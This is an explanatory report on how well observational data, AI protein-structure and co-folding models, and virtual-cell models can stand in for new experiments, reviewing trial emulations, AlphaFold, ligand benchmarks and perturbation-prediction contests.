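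*Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues, 2025) counts an emulation as successful if both the trial and its emulation give significant results in the intended direction. Emulations succeeded in 16 of 19 cases when they included data from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, and in 5 of 10 when they did not. This comparison is confounded because all five trials of asthma and chronic lung disease were in the group without Medicare data.

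Cancer trials are especially difficult to emulate because they select patients by test results and general fitness, which routine records often lack. Huang and colleagues found that emulations had reproduced only 228 of 568 entry conditions. Nine of the 21 emulations with enough data to compare agreed with the trial on both statistical significance and effect size.

### Did the researchers already know the answer?

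All these figures probably overstate how well observational studies in general agree with trials. The RCT-DUPLICATE team picked trials that looked possible to emulate, and dropped any for which it could not measure the key variables, balance the groups or find enough patients. Wang and Schneeweiss also drew up their criteria for a "close" emulation after seeing the results. The BMJ review partly addresses this second problem by applying the criteria to 77 pairs from outside the project. But only 17 of its 49 studies had a public protocol or registration, and researchers whose emulation disagreed with a famous trial may not have published it.

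Copying a known trial also spares researchers some of the hardest choices. Duke-Margolis (2022), a health policy centre, calls designing a study around a hypothetical trial "a fundamentally different task". Researchers also emulate hypothetical trials more often than known ones. Of the 541 papers the reviewers excluded after reading them in full, 446 emulated hypothetical trials.

Observational studies agreed less well with trials in an earlier survey of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that those studies markedly overstated the benefits of treatment, with a ratio of 1.31 for deaths. The difference might be due to poorer design, since the studies were not explicit target trial emulations, or to the researchers not knowing the trial results in advance.

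To separate these explanations, we need well-designed emulations completed before the trials' results were known. RCT-DUPLICATE originally planned to predict the results of seven ongoing trials, according to *Replication of randomized clinical trial results using real-world data*, but Wang and Schneeweiss report only two such predictions. Krüger, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2025) provide a third, partial case in *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes*. They emulated SURPASS-CVOT, a trial that compared tirzepatide with an older diabetes drug, dulaglutide. They finalised their protocol before the trial's results were available, but the results came out while their study was under way. They therefore chose their method in advance, but may not have calculated their estimate before the results came out.

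| Trial | Fixed before the trial's results | Estimate from claims data | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA (two diabetes drugs) | Protocol and estimate | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.05) | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE (two prostate cancer drugs) | Protocol and estimate | 1.35 (0.94 to 1.93) | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) |
| SURPASS-CVOT (two diabetes drugs) | Protocol | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.01) | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01) |

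All three estimates fell inside the corresponding trial's confidence interval, which is encouraging, but guessing "no difference" every time would have done just as well. All three trials also compared two active drugs, and confounding is less likely in an observational comparison of that kind than in one between treated and untreated patients. So these cases don't show that an emulation can discover a large benefit or harm before a trial does.

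Krüger and colleagues also emulated SUSTAIN-6, an older trial of semaglutide whose results they already knew. For heart attacks, strokes and deaths combined, the hazard ratio was 0.68, close to the trial's 0.74. For deaths alone, it was 0.58 (0.48 to 0.71), compared with 1.05 (0.74 to 1.50) in the trial. Krüger and colleagues suspect that doctors had avoided semaglutide for patients who seemed unlikely to live long, and the claims recorded too little about that judgement. With 158,310 eligible patients, the interval was narrow, but it allows only for chance, not for confounding. The comparison with the trial led them to leave deaths out of the main outcome when they studied semaglutide in a wider group of patients.

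### What if nobody has taken the drug yet?

Emulating a trial requires records of patients who already take the drug, so it cannot be done for a new molecule. Krüger and colleagues' observational work also relied on earlier trials. They could study tirzepatide because trials had persuaded regulators to approve it and doctors had then prescribed it to tens of thousands of Americans. In their semaglutide study, they used the drug sitagliptin as a stand-in for a placebo, partly because a large randomised trial had found that it did not affect the heart.

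Genetic data can sometimes help at this stage. If a variant of a gene changes the same protein that a planned drug would change, its carriers have in effect received a weak version of the treatment since conception. A child inherits one of a parent's two copies at random, and wealth, diet and later illness cannot affect which one. *Mendelian randomisation* uses such variants as natural experiments. The variant is an instrumental variable, like the landslide that cut off some of the fertiliser farms. It must therefore affect the disease only through the trait being studied, and it must not be more common in populations that have more of the disease for other reasons.

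People with more HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so several companies developed drugs to raise it. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a genetic variant that raises HDL without much effect on other known risk factors. Based on the observational association, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack, but their odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11). A score built from 14 variants that affect HDL also showed no clear benefit, whereas variants that raise LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, were associated with more heart attacks.

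Trials also showed that raising HDL was not enough. Torcetrapib raised it by 72%, but Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than without it. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL but did not reduce heart attacks or strokes. A related drug, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9%, but it also lowered LDL, which probably explains the benefit. The genetic study appeared after torcetrapib had failed but before the main evacetrapib trial began, so its agreement with the trials was partly a prediction.

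Drug development records provide more general evidence. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to approval if genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease. This is a large advantage, but most programmes fail. If 10% succeeded without genetic support, 26% would with it, and about three-quarters would still fail.

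Part of the reason is that a genetic variant causes a small, lifelong change in one protein, while a drug causes a larger change for a few years, often starting in middle age. A new drug may also have effects that the variant does not. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure through an effect unrelated to its intended target, so no study of that target's gene could have revealed it.

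## Why did protein structure become predictable from existing data?

Researchers can often predict the shape of a protein to within the width of an atom, even when nobody has examined that protein. This is the best case so far for the idea that existing data can replace new experiments. The advance came mostly from AlphaFold, a series of AI systems from Google DeepMind.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Amino acids come in 20 common kinds, and their order in the chain, called the protein's *sequence*, largely determines the shape. The shape affects what the protein can do, such as which molecules it can bind. Biologists can read sequences cheaply from DNA and have collected billions of them. Finding a shape takes months or years of laboratory work, and by 2021 laboratories had found the shapes of only about 100,000 different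 proteins (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021).

Jumper and colleagues explain that simulating protein folding has proved very hard even for medium-sized proteins, because it takes too much computation and the physical models are not accurate enough. By around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun turning to statistical methods based on biology.

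### A test with hidden answers

Every two years since 1994, teams have tested their methods in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. Laboratories withhold structures they have just determined, and the teams submit predictions after receiving only the sequences. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes CASP as doubly blind, because the teams have not seen the structures and the assessors do not know which team made which prediction.

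A common measure of error is the *root-mean-square deviation*, or RMSD. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible, measure the distance d between the two positions of each amino acid, and calculate

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n).

Squaring the distances gives large errors a lot of weight. If 99 amino acids in a chain of 100 are off by 0.5 ångströms and the last one, at a floppy end, is off by 10, the RMSD is 1.1. Jumper and colleagues therefore calculate RMSD over the best-fitting 95% of each chain, which gives 0.5 in this example.

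In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of 87 protein *domains*, which are parts of proteins that fold as units, with a median error of 0.96 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said that year that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem (Randolph, 2026, *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*).

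Jumper and colleagues also ran the system on 3,144 protein chains whose structures became public after its training data ended, leaving out chains with a close relative in the training set. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. The test used whole chains, in which a small error in the angle between two domains can misplace many atoms.

### Fifty years of structures and billions of sequences

AlphaFold 2 depends on two kinds of data. One is the collection of protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. DeepMind trained the system on roughly 170,000 structures, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*. Many of these show the same protein with different partners or under different conditions. The archive's American branch has used a figure of about $100,000 for the average cost of redoing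 one structure. At that rate, redoing 170,000 would cost about $17 billion.

The structures in the archive come from experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, a researcher typically puts a gene into bacteria so that they make the protein, then purifies the protein, crystallizes it and fires X-rays at the crystals. Because the researcher chose the sequence, no confounder can explain the link between sequence and shape.

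The other kind of data is related sequences from many species. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one is positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation makes the negative one positive, they repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes the other one negative restores the attraction. As a result, the two positions might have opposite charges in 900 of 1,000 related sequences. If each were positive half the time and they varied independently, they would have opposite charges in about 500. The correlation suggests that the two positions are next to each other in the folded protein, even if they are 60 places apart in the chain.

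Evolution resembles a natural experiment because mutations arise regardless of whether the protein needs them, and natural selection then favours the combinations that work. However, two positions in a protein can vary together across the surviving sequences without touching. Species with a recent common ancestor have inherited the same amino acids at both positions, so ancestry is a confounder. Two positions that both touch a third may also vary together. The databases also contain very few proteins that don't work, because natural selection removed most of them.

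AlphaFold 2 lines up the related sequences in rows, so that each column shows one position in many species. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses the sequences and the table to update each other. Some updates involve three positions at a time, because the distances between them must be possible in a real shape. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. The last part of the network starts with every amino acid at the same point and moves them step by step into a folded shape. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

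The system can also learn from proteins whose shapes are unknown. Jumper and colleagues used a trained version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new version on both those predictions and the measured structures. The new version was considerably more accurate. This took no further laboratory work, but the first version's predictions were useful only because it had learned from measured structures.

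### Why proteins suited this approach

The question of what shape a protein takes often has a definite answer, because many proteins have one main shape that a list of coordinates can describe. Laboratories around the world submit these coordinates in a standard format, and their measurements agree well. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared structures of the same protein from two different kinds of crystal and found a median difference of only 0.6 ångströms.

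The existing data also cover natural proteins densely, because these proteins reuse a limited range of folds and a new one usually has many relatives among the billions of known sequences. AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which have no such relatives, as Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. There is no comparable dataset for training models of how cells respond to drugs.

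CASP also provided an unusually clean test. Each round scores advance predictions for dozens of proteins, whereas such predictions are rare among emulated drug trials. Randolph reports that, in Moult's view, DeepMind picked the problem partly because it could find out for itself whether it had succeeded.

### How close are the predictions to real crystals?

An X-ray experiment yields a *density map*, which shows where the electrons in the crystal are, and the researcher builds a model of the protein to fit it. Terwilliger and colleagues took 102 maps made without using the published models and measured how well those models and AlphaFold's predictions matched them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The published models averaged 0.86 and the predictions 0.56. When they bent each prediction to remove large-scale distortions, the predictions' average rose to 0.67.

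The published models had an advantage because researchers had built them to fit the same X-ray data. The proteins were also probably harder than average, since according to *AlphaFold two years on*, they came from a set of 215 for which the usual shortcut, starting from a similar known structure, had probably failed. A fairer standard is how much two crystals of the same protein differ. The predictions were off by a median of 1.0 ångströms, compared with 0.6 between crystals. Among amino acids that AlphaFold had predicted with moderate or high confidence, 7% had side chains (the part that varies from one kind of amino acid to another) in positions that clearly conflicted with the data. The figure between crystals was 2%.

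AlphaFold's confidence scores are informative, but some confident predictions are wrong:

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

Only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins have an AlphaFold confidence score above 90 out of 100, partly because many human proteins have stretches with no fixed shape. Errors of about an ångström hardly matter to a biologist tracing how distantly related proteins evolved, but they can mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a protein tightly.

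Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and recommend experiments to confirm the details. The predictions also make those experiments easier. An X-ray detector records the brightness of each spot but not the phase of the waves, which researchers need to calculate a map of the protein's electron density. A roughly correct model can provide estimates of the phases, and AlphaFold's predictions did so for 208 of 215 difficult structures.

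### Proteins that change shape

Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, often when they bind a *ligand*, a smaller molecule such as a drug. AlphaFold 2 takes only sequences and known structures as input, so it has no information about what the protein is bound to. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict the protein and its ligand together, which researchers call *co-folding*. In principle, it could show how a ligand changes the protein's shape.

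Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested this on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. In 20 of their experimental structures, a loop had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. In 19 structures, the protein's backbone had twisted, and AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists, along with eight that hadn't happened. Kim and colleagues concede that the way the proteins packed together in the crystals may have helped stabilise some of these shapes.

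Even when a model correctly predicts a protein's second shape, it may be reproducing a structure from its training data. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes such successes to memorisation.

### Eleven phenylalanines in a pocket

Masters and colleagues changed proteins' sequences to test whether co-folding models' predictions would change as physics requires. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They replaced all 11 amino acids around the ATP with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water. This should fill the pocket and force the ATP out. Two of the models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1, still placed the ATP entirely inside the pocket. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 changed their predictions somewhat but still tended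 to place the ATP at the original site. In several predictions, atoms overlapped.

The training data included CDK2 with ATP, but three of the four systems did much the same with a complex that was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the original protein stayed in the same position after the researchers disrupted the pocket.

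Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected answers come from chemical reasoning. Another test, in which the researchers replaced the amino acids with glycine, the smallest one, is less convincing because it leaves space where the ATP might still sit. A co-folding system also has to put the ligand somewhere, even if it would not bind in reality, but a prediction with overlapping atoms is wrong either way. The systems do respond to some changes. When the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar so that it no longer suited its pocket, Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first methyl group, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

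One likely reason for the failures is that natural proteins resembling CDK2 nearly always bind ATP, because natural selection removed most of the versions that couldn't. A system can therefore do well on natural proteins by recognising the family, but this doesn't work when researchers alter the sequence themselves. Disease-causing mutations raise a similar problem. According to DeepMind's guidance for its database, AlphaFold is not expected to show a protein unfolding because of a single damaging mutation.

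### Familiar and unfamiliar ligands

Drug designers are often interested in ligands unlike any tried before. Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called "Runs N' Poses" from 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff for four co-folding systems. For each complex, they looked for the most similar one in the training data. They calculated similarity by multiplying the share of the pocket the two complexes have in common by the overlap between their ligands in shape and chemical features. For example, if the complexes have 80% of the pocket in common and their ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100.

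A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's RMSD was below 2 ångströms and its distances from the surrounding protein were also accurate. All four systems became less accurate as similarity fell. This may partly explain AlphaFold 3's earlier score of about 81% on an older benchmark, PoseBusters, where 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50.

The unfamiliar complexes do not seem to be inherently harder. Škrinjar and colleagues also tried a conventional *docking* program, which uses approximate physics to find the best position for a ligand in a rigid protein. When they gave it the protein's true shape, it did about equally well at every level of similarity. On familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, although in practice a chemist would not know for certain which complex to copy.

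Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more database entries of the same kind than Boltz-1. More of the test complexes were therefore familiar to it, but it did no better on the unfamiliar ones. Škrinjar and colleagues point out that co-folding systems lack evolutionary data comparable to what helped AlphaFold 2. A newly designed drug has no relatives in other species whose mutations would show which parts of the protein it touches. Accuracy was somewhat better for molecules such as ATP, which appear in the training data bound to many different proteins.

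*Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, another independent benchmark, also found that co-folding generally beats older methods but struggles with new binding positions.

Kim and colleagues obtained more encouraging results using 489 usable, previously undisclosed structures of ligands bound to Mac1. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3's errors were not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data. However, up to 326 earlier structures of Mac1 with ligands had been public before training ended, so the pocket was well represented in the available data. A chemically new ligand can bind there in much the same way as a known one, so the result is compatible with Runs N' Poses. It suggests that co-folding can help a drug project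 once a laboratory has determined many structures of the target.

The strongest claim about unfamiliar complexes comes from a developer, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of DeepMind. It announced in February 2026 that its system IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the complexes in Runs N' Poses least similar to the training data. Clinical Laboratory International gives the company's figures as 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. This part of the benchmark is small, and *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested only 90 ligands from it. With 90 ligands, a score of 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole 27-point difference.

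The answers to this test were already public, however, so it was not blind like CASP. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called IsoDDE "a major advance" but said that outsiders know none of the details. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda noted that Isomorphic had sought access to other companies' private structures. If it trained IsoDDE on any of these, complexes that look unfamiliar compared with the public archive may have resembled structures in its training data. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team is making gains without them.

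In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) claimed that its models "push predictions towards experimental accuracy", but none of its drug candidates had entered clinical trials. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the results.

### Can prediction replace the laboratory?

A biologist who wants the general shape of a natural protein can often find it without a new experiment, by looking it up among AlphaFold's 200 million predictions. Laboratories had measured only about 100,000 proteins by 2021. AlphaFold 2 can also predict shapes when no similar structure is known, so it does more than find the nearest match. This is strong evidence against a strict version of the information claim, in which a fixed body of data shows little beyond the cases it covers. Success in predicting from old experiments does not affect the causal claim.

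The results for ligands support a second interpretation, that a large experimental record made AlphaFold 2 possible. Co-folding systems use similar methods and the same archive, but the archive contains relatively little data on drug-like molecules, and there is no evolutionary data on them to supplement it. These systems' predictions are much less reliable for cases unlike the known examples, and researchers needed new experiments to discover this.

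IsoDDE could change this assessment. If its results hold up and it learned only from public data, better methods can extract much more from that data than AlphaFold 3 did. If private structures made the difference, that would suggest that more experiments lead to better predictions. Isomorphic has not published enough for outsiders to tell which is true. Škrinjar and colleagues recommend building more physics into the models and collecting more structures, perhaps from drug companies' archives or from OpenBind, a consortium that plans to determine protein–ligand structures on a large scale.

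## Can a cell's response to a change be predicted without making the change?

A drug developer cannot tell from a protein's shape how a cell will react when a drug blocks that protein. Biologists usually find out by blocking the protein, or turning down its gene, and measuring what else changes. A *virtual cell* is a model meant to predict the reaction without the experiment. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, a report on a yearly prediction contest, describes the hope that researchers could try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the most promising ones in the laboratory.

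Nearly every cell in the human body has the same 20,000 or so protein-coding genes, but a neuron and a liver cell use different ones. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, which usually carries the instructions for making a protein. *Gene expression* is the amount of RNA a cell has from each gene. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* counts these RNA molecules in each of thousands of cells at once. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the counts are very noisy because the amount of RNA fluctuates and the method catches only some of each cell's molecules.

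### Atlases and screens

Public databases contain measurements of more than 100 million cells. Many come from *atlases*, which record undisturbed cells from different tissues. Atlas data are observational, so by the causal hierarchy theorem, adding more such data does not in general show whether one gene switches on another.

In a *perturbation screen*, researchers intervene in cells using CRISPR, a molecular tool that uses a short RNA guide to find a chosen stretch of DNA. One version of CRISPR turns a gene's expression down, which biologists call a *knockdown*, and another turns it up. In a method called Perturb-seq, researchers give a large pool of cells many different guides, so that each cell typically gets one. They then sequence the cells and identify which guide each received. Control cells get a guide that targets nothing. Chance largely decides which cell gets which guide, so a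 screen resembles thousands of small randomised trials that share a control group.

No laboratory can screen every combination of genetic changes in every type of cell. Twenty thousand genes make about 200 million pairs, and the same change can have different effects in different types of cell. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) notes that many of the cells doctors care about, such as those that don't multiply outside the body, are difficult or impossible to perturb directly.

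Several groups therefore used the atlases to train *foundation models*, large neural networks that learn general patterns from a huge dataset and that researchers can then adapt to particular tasks. Geneformer's developers wrote that their model had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics". If that were true, a model could learn from undisturbed cells how they would respond to a disturbance.

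### Seven neural networks and one sum

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this claim in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other neural networks (GEARS and CPA) with deliberately simple formulas.

Their first test used a screen of K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, in which 100 genes had been made more active one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained all seven models on the 100 single genes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the other 62. They repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

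One of the simple formulas, the *additive baseline*, predicts the expression of every gene after a double change as

y(A) + y(B) − y(control),

where y(A) and y(B) are the measured expression after changing A or B alone. Expression here is on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an undisturbed cell has 8 RNA molecules from some gene, turning up A alone gives 16, and turning up B alone gives 32. If each step on the scale is a doubling, these are 3, 4 and 5, so the prediction for both together is 4 + 5 − 3 = 6, or 64 molecules. In other words, A doubles the gene's expression, B quadruples it, and both together multiply it by eight. The formula has nothing to learn and uses no data on pairs.

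All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues measured error as the distance between predicted and observed expression across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, and got the same overall result for the genes that changed most.

The sum can never predict a surprise. In the example, the true count might be 40 molecules, because the two effects partly overlap ("buffering"), or 100, because they reinforce each other ("synergy"). The researchers found 5,035 such surprises among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. None of the neural networks found the surprises better than a formula that always predicts no change. That formula gets some right because predicting an unchanged count of 8 molecules, when the sum is 64, amounts to predicting strong buffering. The neural networks also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely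 predicted synergy, and were usually wrong when they did.

In a second test, models predicted the effects of turning down genes that had not been perturbed in their training data. The test used three datasets, two from K562 cells and one from a line of retinal cells called RPE1. No neural network consistently beat the simplest method, the *mean baseline*, which predicts the average response to all the training perturbations, whichever gene is turned down.

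To make the comparison fairer, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues invited the developers of all the models to check their code. When CPA's developers sent a correction that made its results worse, the team reported the original results. But scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, and Geneformer's developers had deliberately left cancer cell lines out of its training data. The study covers four datasets, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

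### Whose knowledge helped?

The most informative part of the study is about training data. The researchers built a linear model that describes each measured gene with ten numbers and each perturbation with another ten, and learns how to combine them. They could then take some of these numbers from other sources and test whether the predictions improved.

The linear model beat the mean baseline when it used descriptions of genes that scGPT or scFoundation had learned from atlases, but it did not consistently beat the same model without outside descriptions. When it used descriptions of perturbations from another screen, it consistently beat everything else in the test. The paper concludes that pretraining on atlases gave only a small benefit over random numbers, while pretraining on perturbation data made predictions more accurate.

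This result would be expected if undisturbed cells contain little information about the effects of disturbing them, but the comparison also favored the linear model. That model can use another screen to describe a knockdown only if the screen includes a knockdown of the same gene. It was therefore transferring a measured result from one experiment to another, usually in a different cell line, and it did better for genes that behaved similarly in both lines. The atlas models had no measurements of that knockdown from any experiment. The study therefore shows that an experiment on the same gene in other cells helps prediction more than a great many observations of undisturbed cells, but it does not show how much screens of other genes would help.

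Some later evidence fits the same pattern. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) found that gene descriptions derived from text were competitive with those learned from cells on some measures of perturbation prediction. What biologists write about a gene draws on past experiments, so the text-based descriptions do too.

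### Were the scores at fault?

Miller, Mejia and colleagues argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the simple formulas did well mainly because of the metrics researchers had used. A good metric should at least distinguish a useless prediction from an excellent one. As the excellent prediction, they used a second sample of cells that had received the same perturbation.

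An invented example shows how a score can fail this test. Suppose a knockdown changes 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every gene. The table gives the expected sum of squared errors for three predictions.

| Prediction | Error over all 1,000 genes | Error over the 10 affected genes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20 | 10.1 |
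| A repeat of the experiment | 20 | 0.2 |
| 500 genes change by one unit, including the right 10 | 500 | 0.1 |

When all 1,000 genes are scored, repeating the experiment predicts the result no better than assuming nothing changes, because the repeat has its own noise in every gene. When only the ten affected genes are scored, the repeat is about 50 times better. Miller and colleagues therefore favour scores that give more weight to strongly affected genes, or that rank predictions against one another. In a comparison using 14 datasets and 13 scores, they report that neural networks beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines on the well-calibrated scores, and sometimes beat the additive sum too.

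This is a serious objection to the mean baseline's victories. A model that beats the mean on such scores has learned something about particular genes. But beating an uninformative baseline is a weak test, and "in some cases" means that a simple sum, which requires no training, still often predicts pairs better than the models do. The last row of the table shows a further risk. A score computed only on genes known to have changed barely drops when a model predicts hundreds of changes that never happened. The 2026 journal version also has a more cautious title, which claims only that the models "can" outperform baselines.

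Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found a different fault in the usual scores. Most of them compare perturbed cells with control cells, and the two groups can differ in ways that have little to do with which gene was targeted. In the RPE1 screen, 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting and growing phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of controls. Many of the knockdowns damage chromosomes, which makes RPE1 cells stop dividing. A model that predicts "the cell stops dividing" for every gene will therefore score well, even though its predictions don't distinguish one gene from another.

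Predicting the average response beat GEARS, CPA and scGPT on all ten datasets by the most common score. When Viñas Torné and colleagues scored only the 20 most affected genes, scGPT won on three datasets in which different perturbations had the least in common. Their own method compares each perturbation with the average perturbed cell instead of with the controls. By that standard, some models partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions, but predicting the response to a new perturbation was substantially harder than it appears from the usual scores.

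According to both critiques, models got too much credit under the old scores for predicting the average response. Miller and colleagues have shown that this hid some real learning by neural networks, and Viñas Torné and colleagues have shown that it also made the networks look better than they were.

### Learning from experiments alone

Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues at the drug company GSK (*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, 2025) pooled results from many perturbation experiments, including experiments with drugs, and made less use of undisturbed cells. Their model labels each result with the perturbation, the type of cell and what the experimenters measured. It then predicts missing results, such as a drug's effect on one cell line, from that drug's effects on other lines and other drugs' effects on the same line.

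The model predicted held-out results better than GEARS, CPA and models built on Geneformer and scGPT, and it improved as the researchers added more experiments. It also predicted that simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, would raise the expression of *PKD1*, a gene whose failure causes a kidney disease. Earlier experiments give mixed support for this prediction. Statins raised the gene's expression in a line of pancreatic cancer cells, but a related statin had no significant effect on it in mice.

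This is good evidence that existing experimental data contain answers that nobody has yet extracted. But the model represents each cell type only by a label, so it can't predict anything about a type missing from its training experiments.

### The contest of 2025

Published comparisons use data that developers may have seen. To create a blind test like the one for protein structure, Arc Institute measured 300 knockdowns in human embryonic stem cells, with about 1,000 cells for each, and ran a public contest. *PRiMeFlow* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants received the results of 150 knockdowns for training, while the organizers used 50 for the public ranking during the contest and 100 for the final result. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and over 300 entered the final round.

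Three scores determined the ranking. The first measured whether each prediction was closer to the right knockdown than to the others, the second measured whether it identified the right genes as going up or down, and the third measured its average error over all genes. Almost every entry had a higher average error than a baseline that predicted the mean. Doing worse than this baseline was not penalized, so the leading teams ignored average error and worked on the other two scores. One team showed that exaggerating predictions could raise the first score. The blog post *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* by gmdbioinformatics (2025) claims that some transformations of random data scored better than the top models.

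The winning team, from the company BioMap, combined a neural network with statistics such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team reported that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines. The third-placed team mostly averaged the results of knockdowns in other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how the company came 15th with a type of regression first published in 1970.

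After the problem with average error became clear, the organisers added a prize for the best overall performance on seven scores. Altos Labs won it with a neural network that starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into realistic cells. Altos had trained it on about seven million cells, including some from its own perturbation screens. Arc Institute concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics", although they had improved at telling perturbations apart and finding affected genes.

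### Cells that nobody has perturbed

A virtual cell would be most useful for cell types that researchers cannot easily experiment on. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and three simple baselines on cell lines and human donors left out of the training data. In one test, the methods predicted how immune cells from a new donor would respond to interferon, a signal that the body uses against viruses. All nine methods' predictions correlated above 0.9 with the measured response, but only about 35% of the 50 genes that each method predicted would change most were correct.

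When Mao and colleagues chose test cell lines that were unlike the training lines, rather than choosing them at random, the overlap between the predicted and true top 50 genes fell by 21%, while the correlation fell by only 3%. A researcher who wants to know which genes respond would therefore learn little from a high correlation.

For new drugs, two of the methods correctly predicted whether an affected gene's activity would rise or fall about 81% of the time, but they predicted responses less than a third of the real size. A simple additive baseline got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

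Arc Institute's 2026 contest was entirely about predicting responses in unfamiliar cells. The institute measured the effects of gene knockdowns in six cell lines, but gave entrants only the undisturbed state of each line and a list of genes. Three lines were used for the public ranking and the other three for the final ranking. Entrants could train on any data, and were judged on six scores instead of three.

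The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the top three of the 805 teams that finished Arc's virtual cell competition. Arc announced the results in November.

| Team | Score | Main sources of data |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a maker of sequencing machines | 0.4399 | Its own perturbation screens, in more than 200 cell lines |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public perturbation datasets from 128 studies |
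| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | A foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, combined with existing knockdown results |

All five leading teams started from knockdowns already measured in other cells, then adjusted the results to suit the new cell line. Public screens of K562 cells included 277 of the 300 test genes, and screens of two other lines included 298. Even Xaira, which had a large foundation model, did not rely on the model's output alone.

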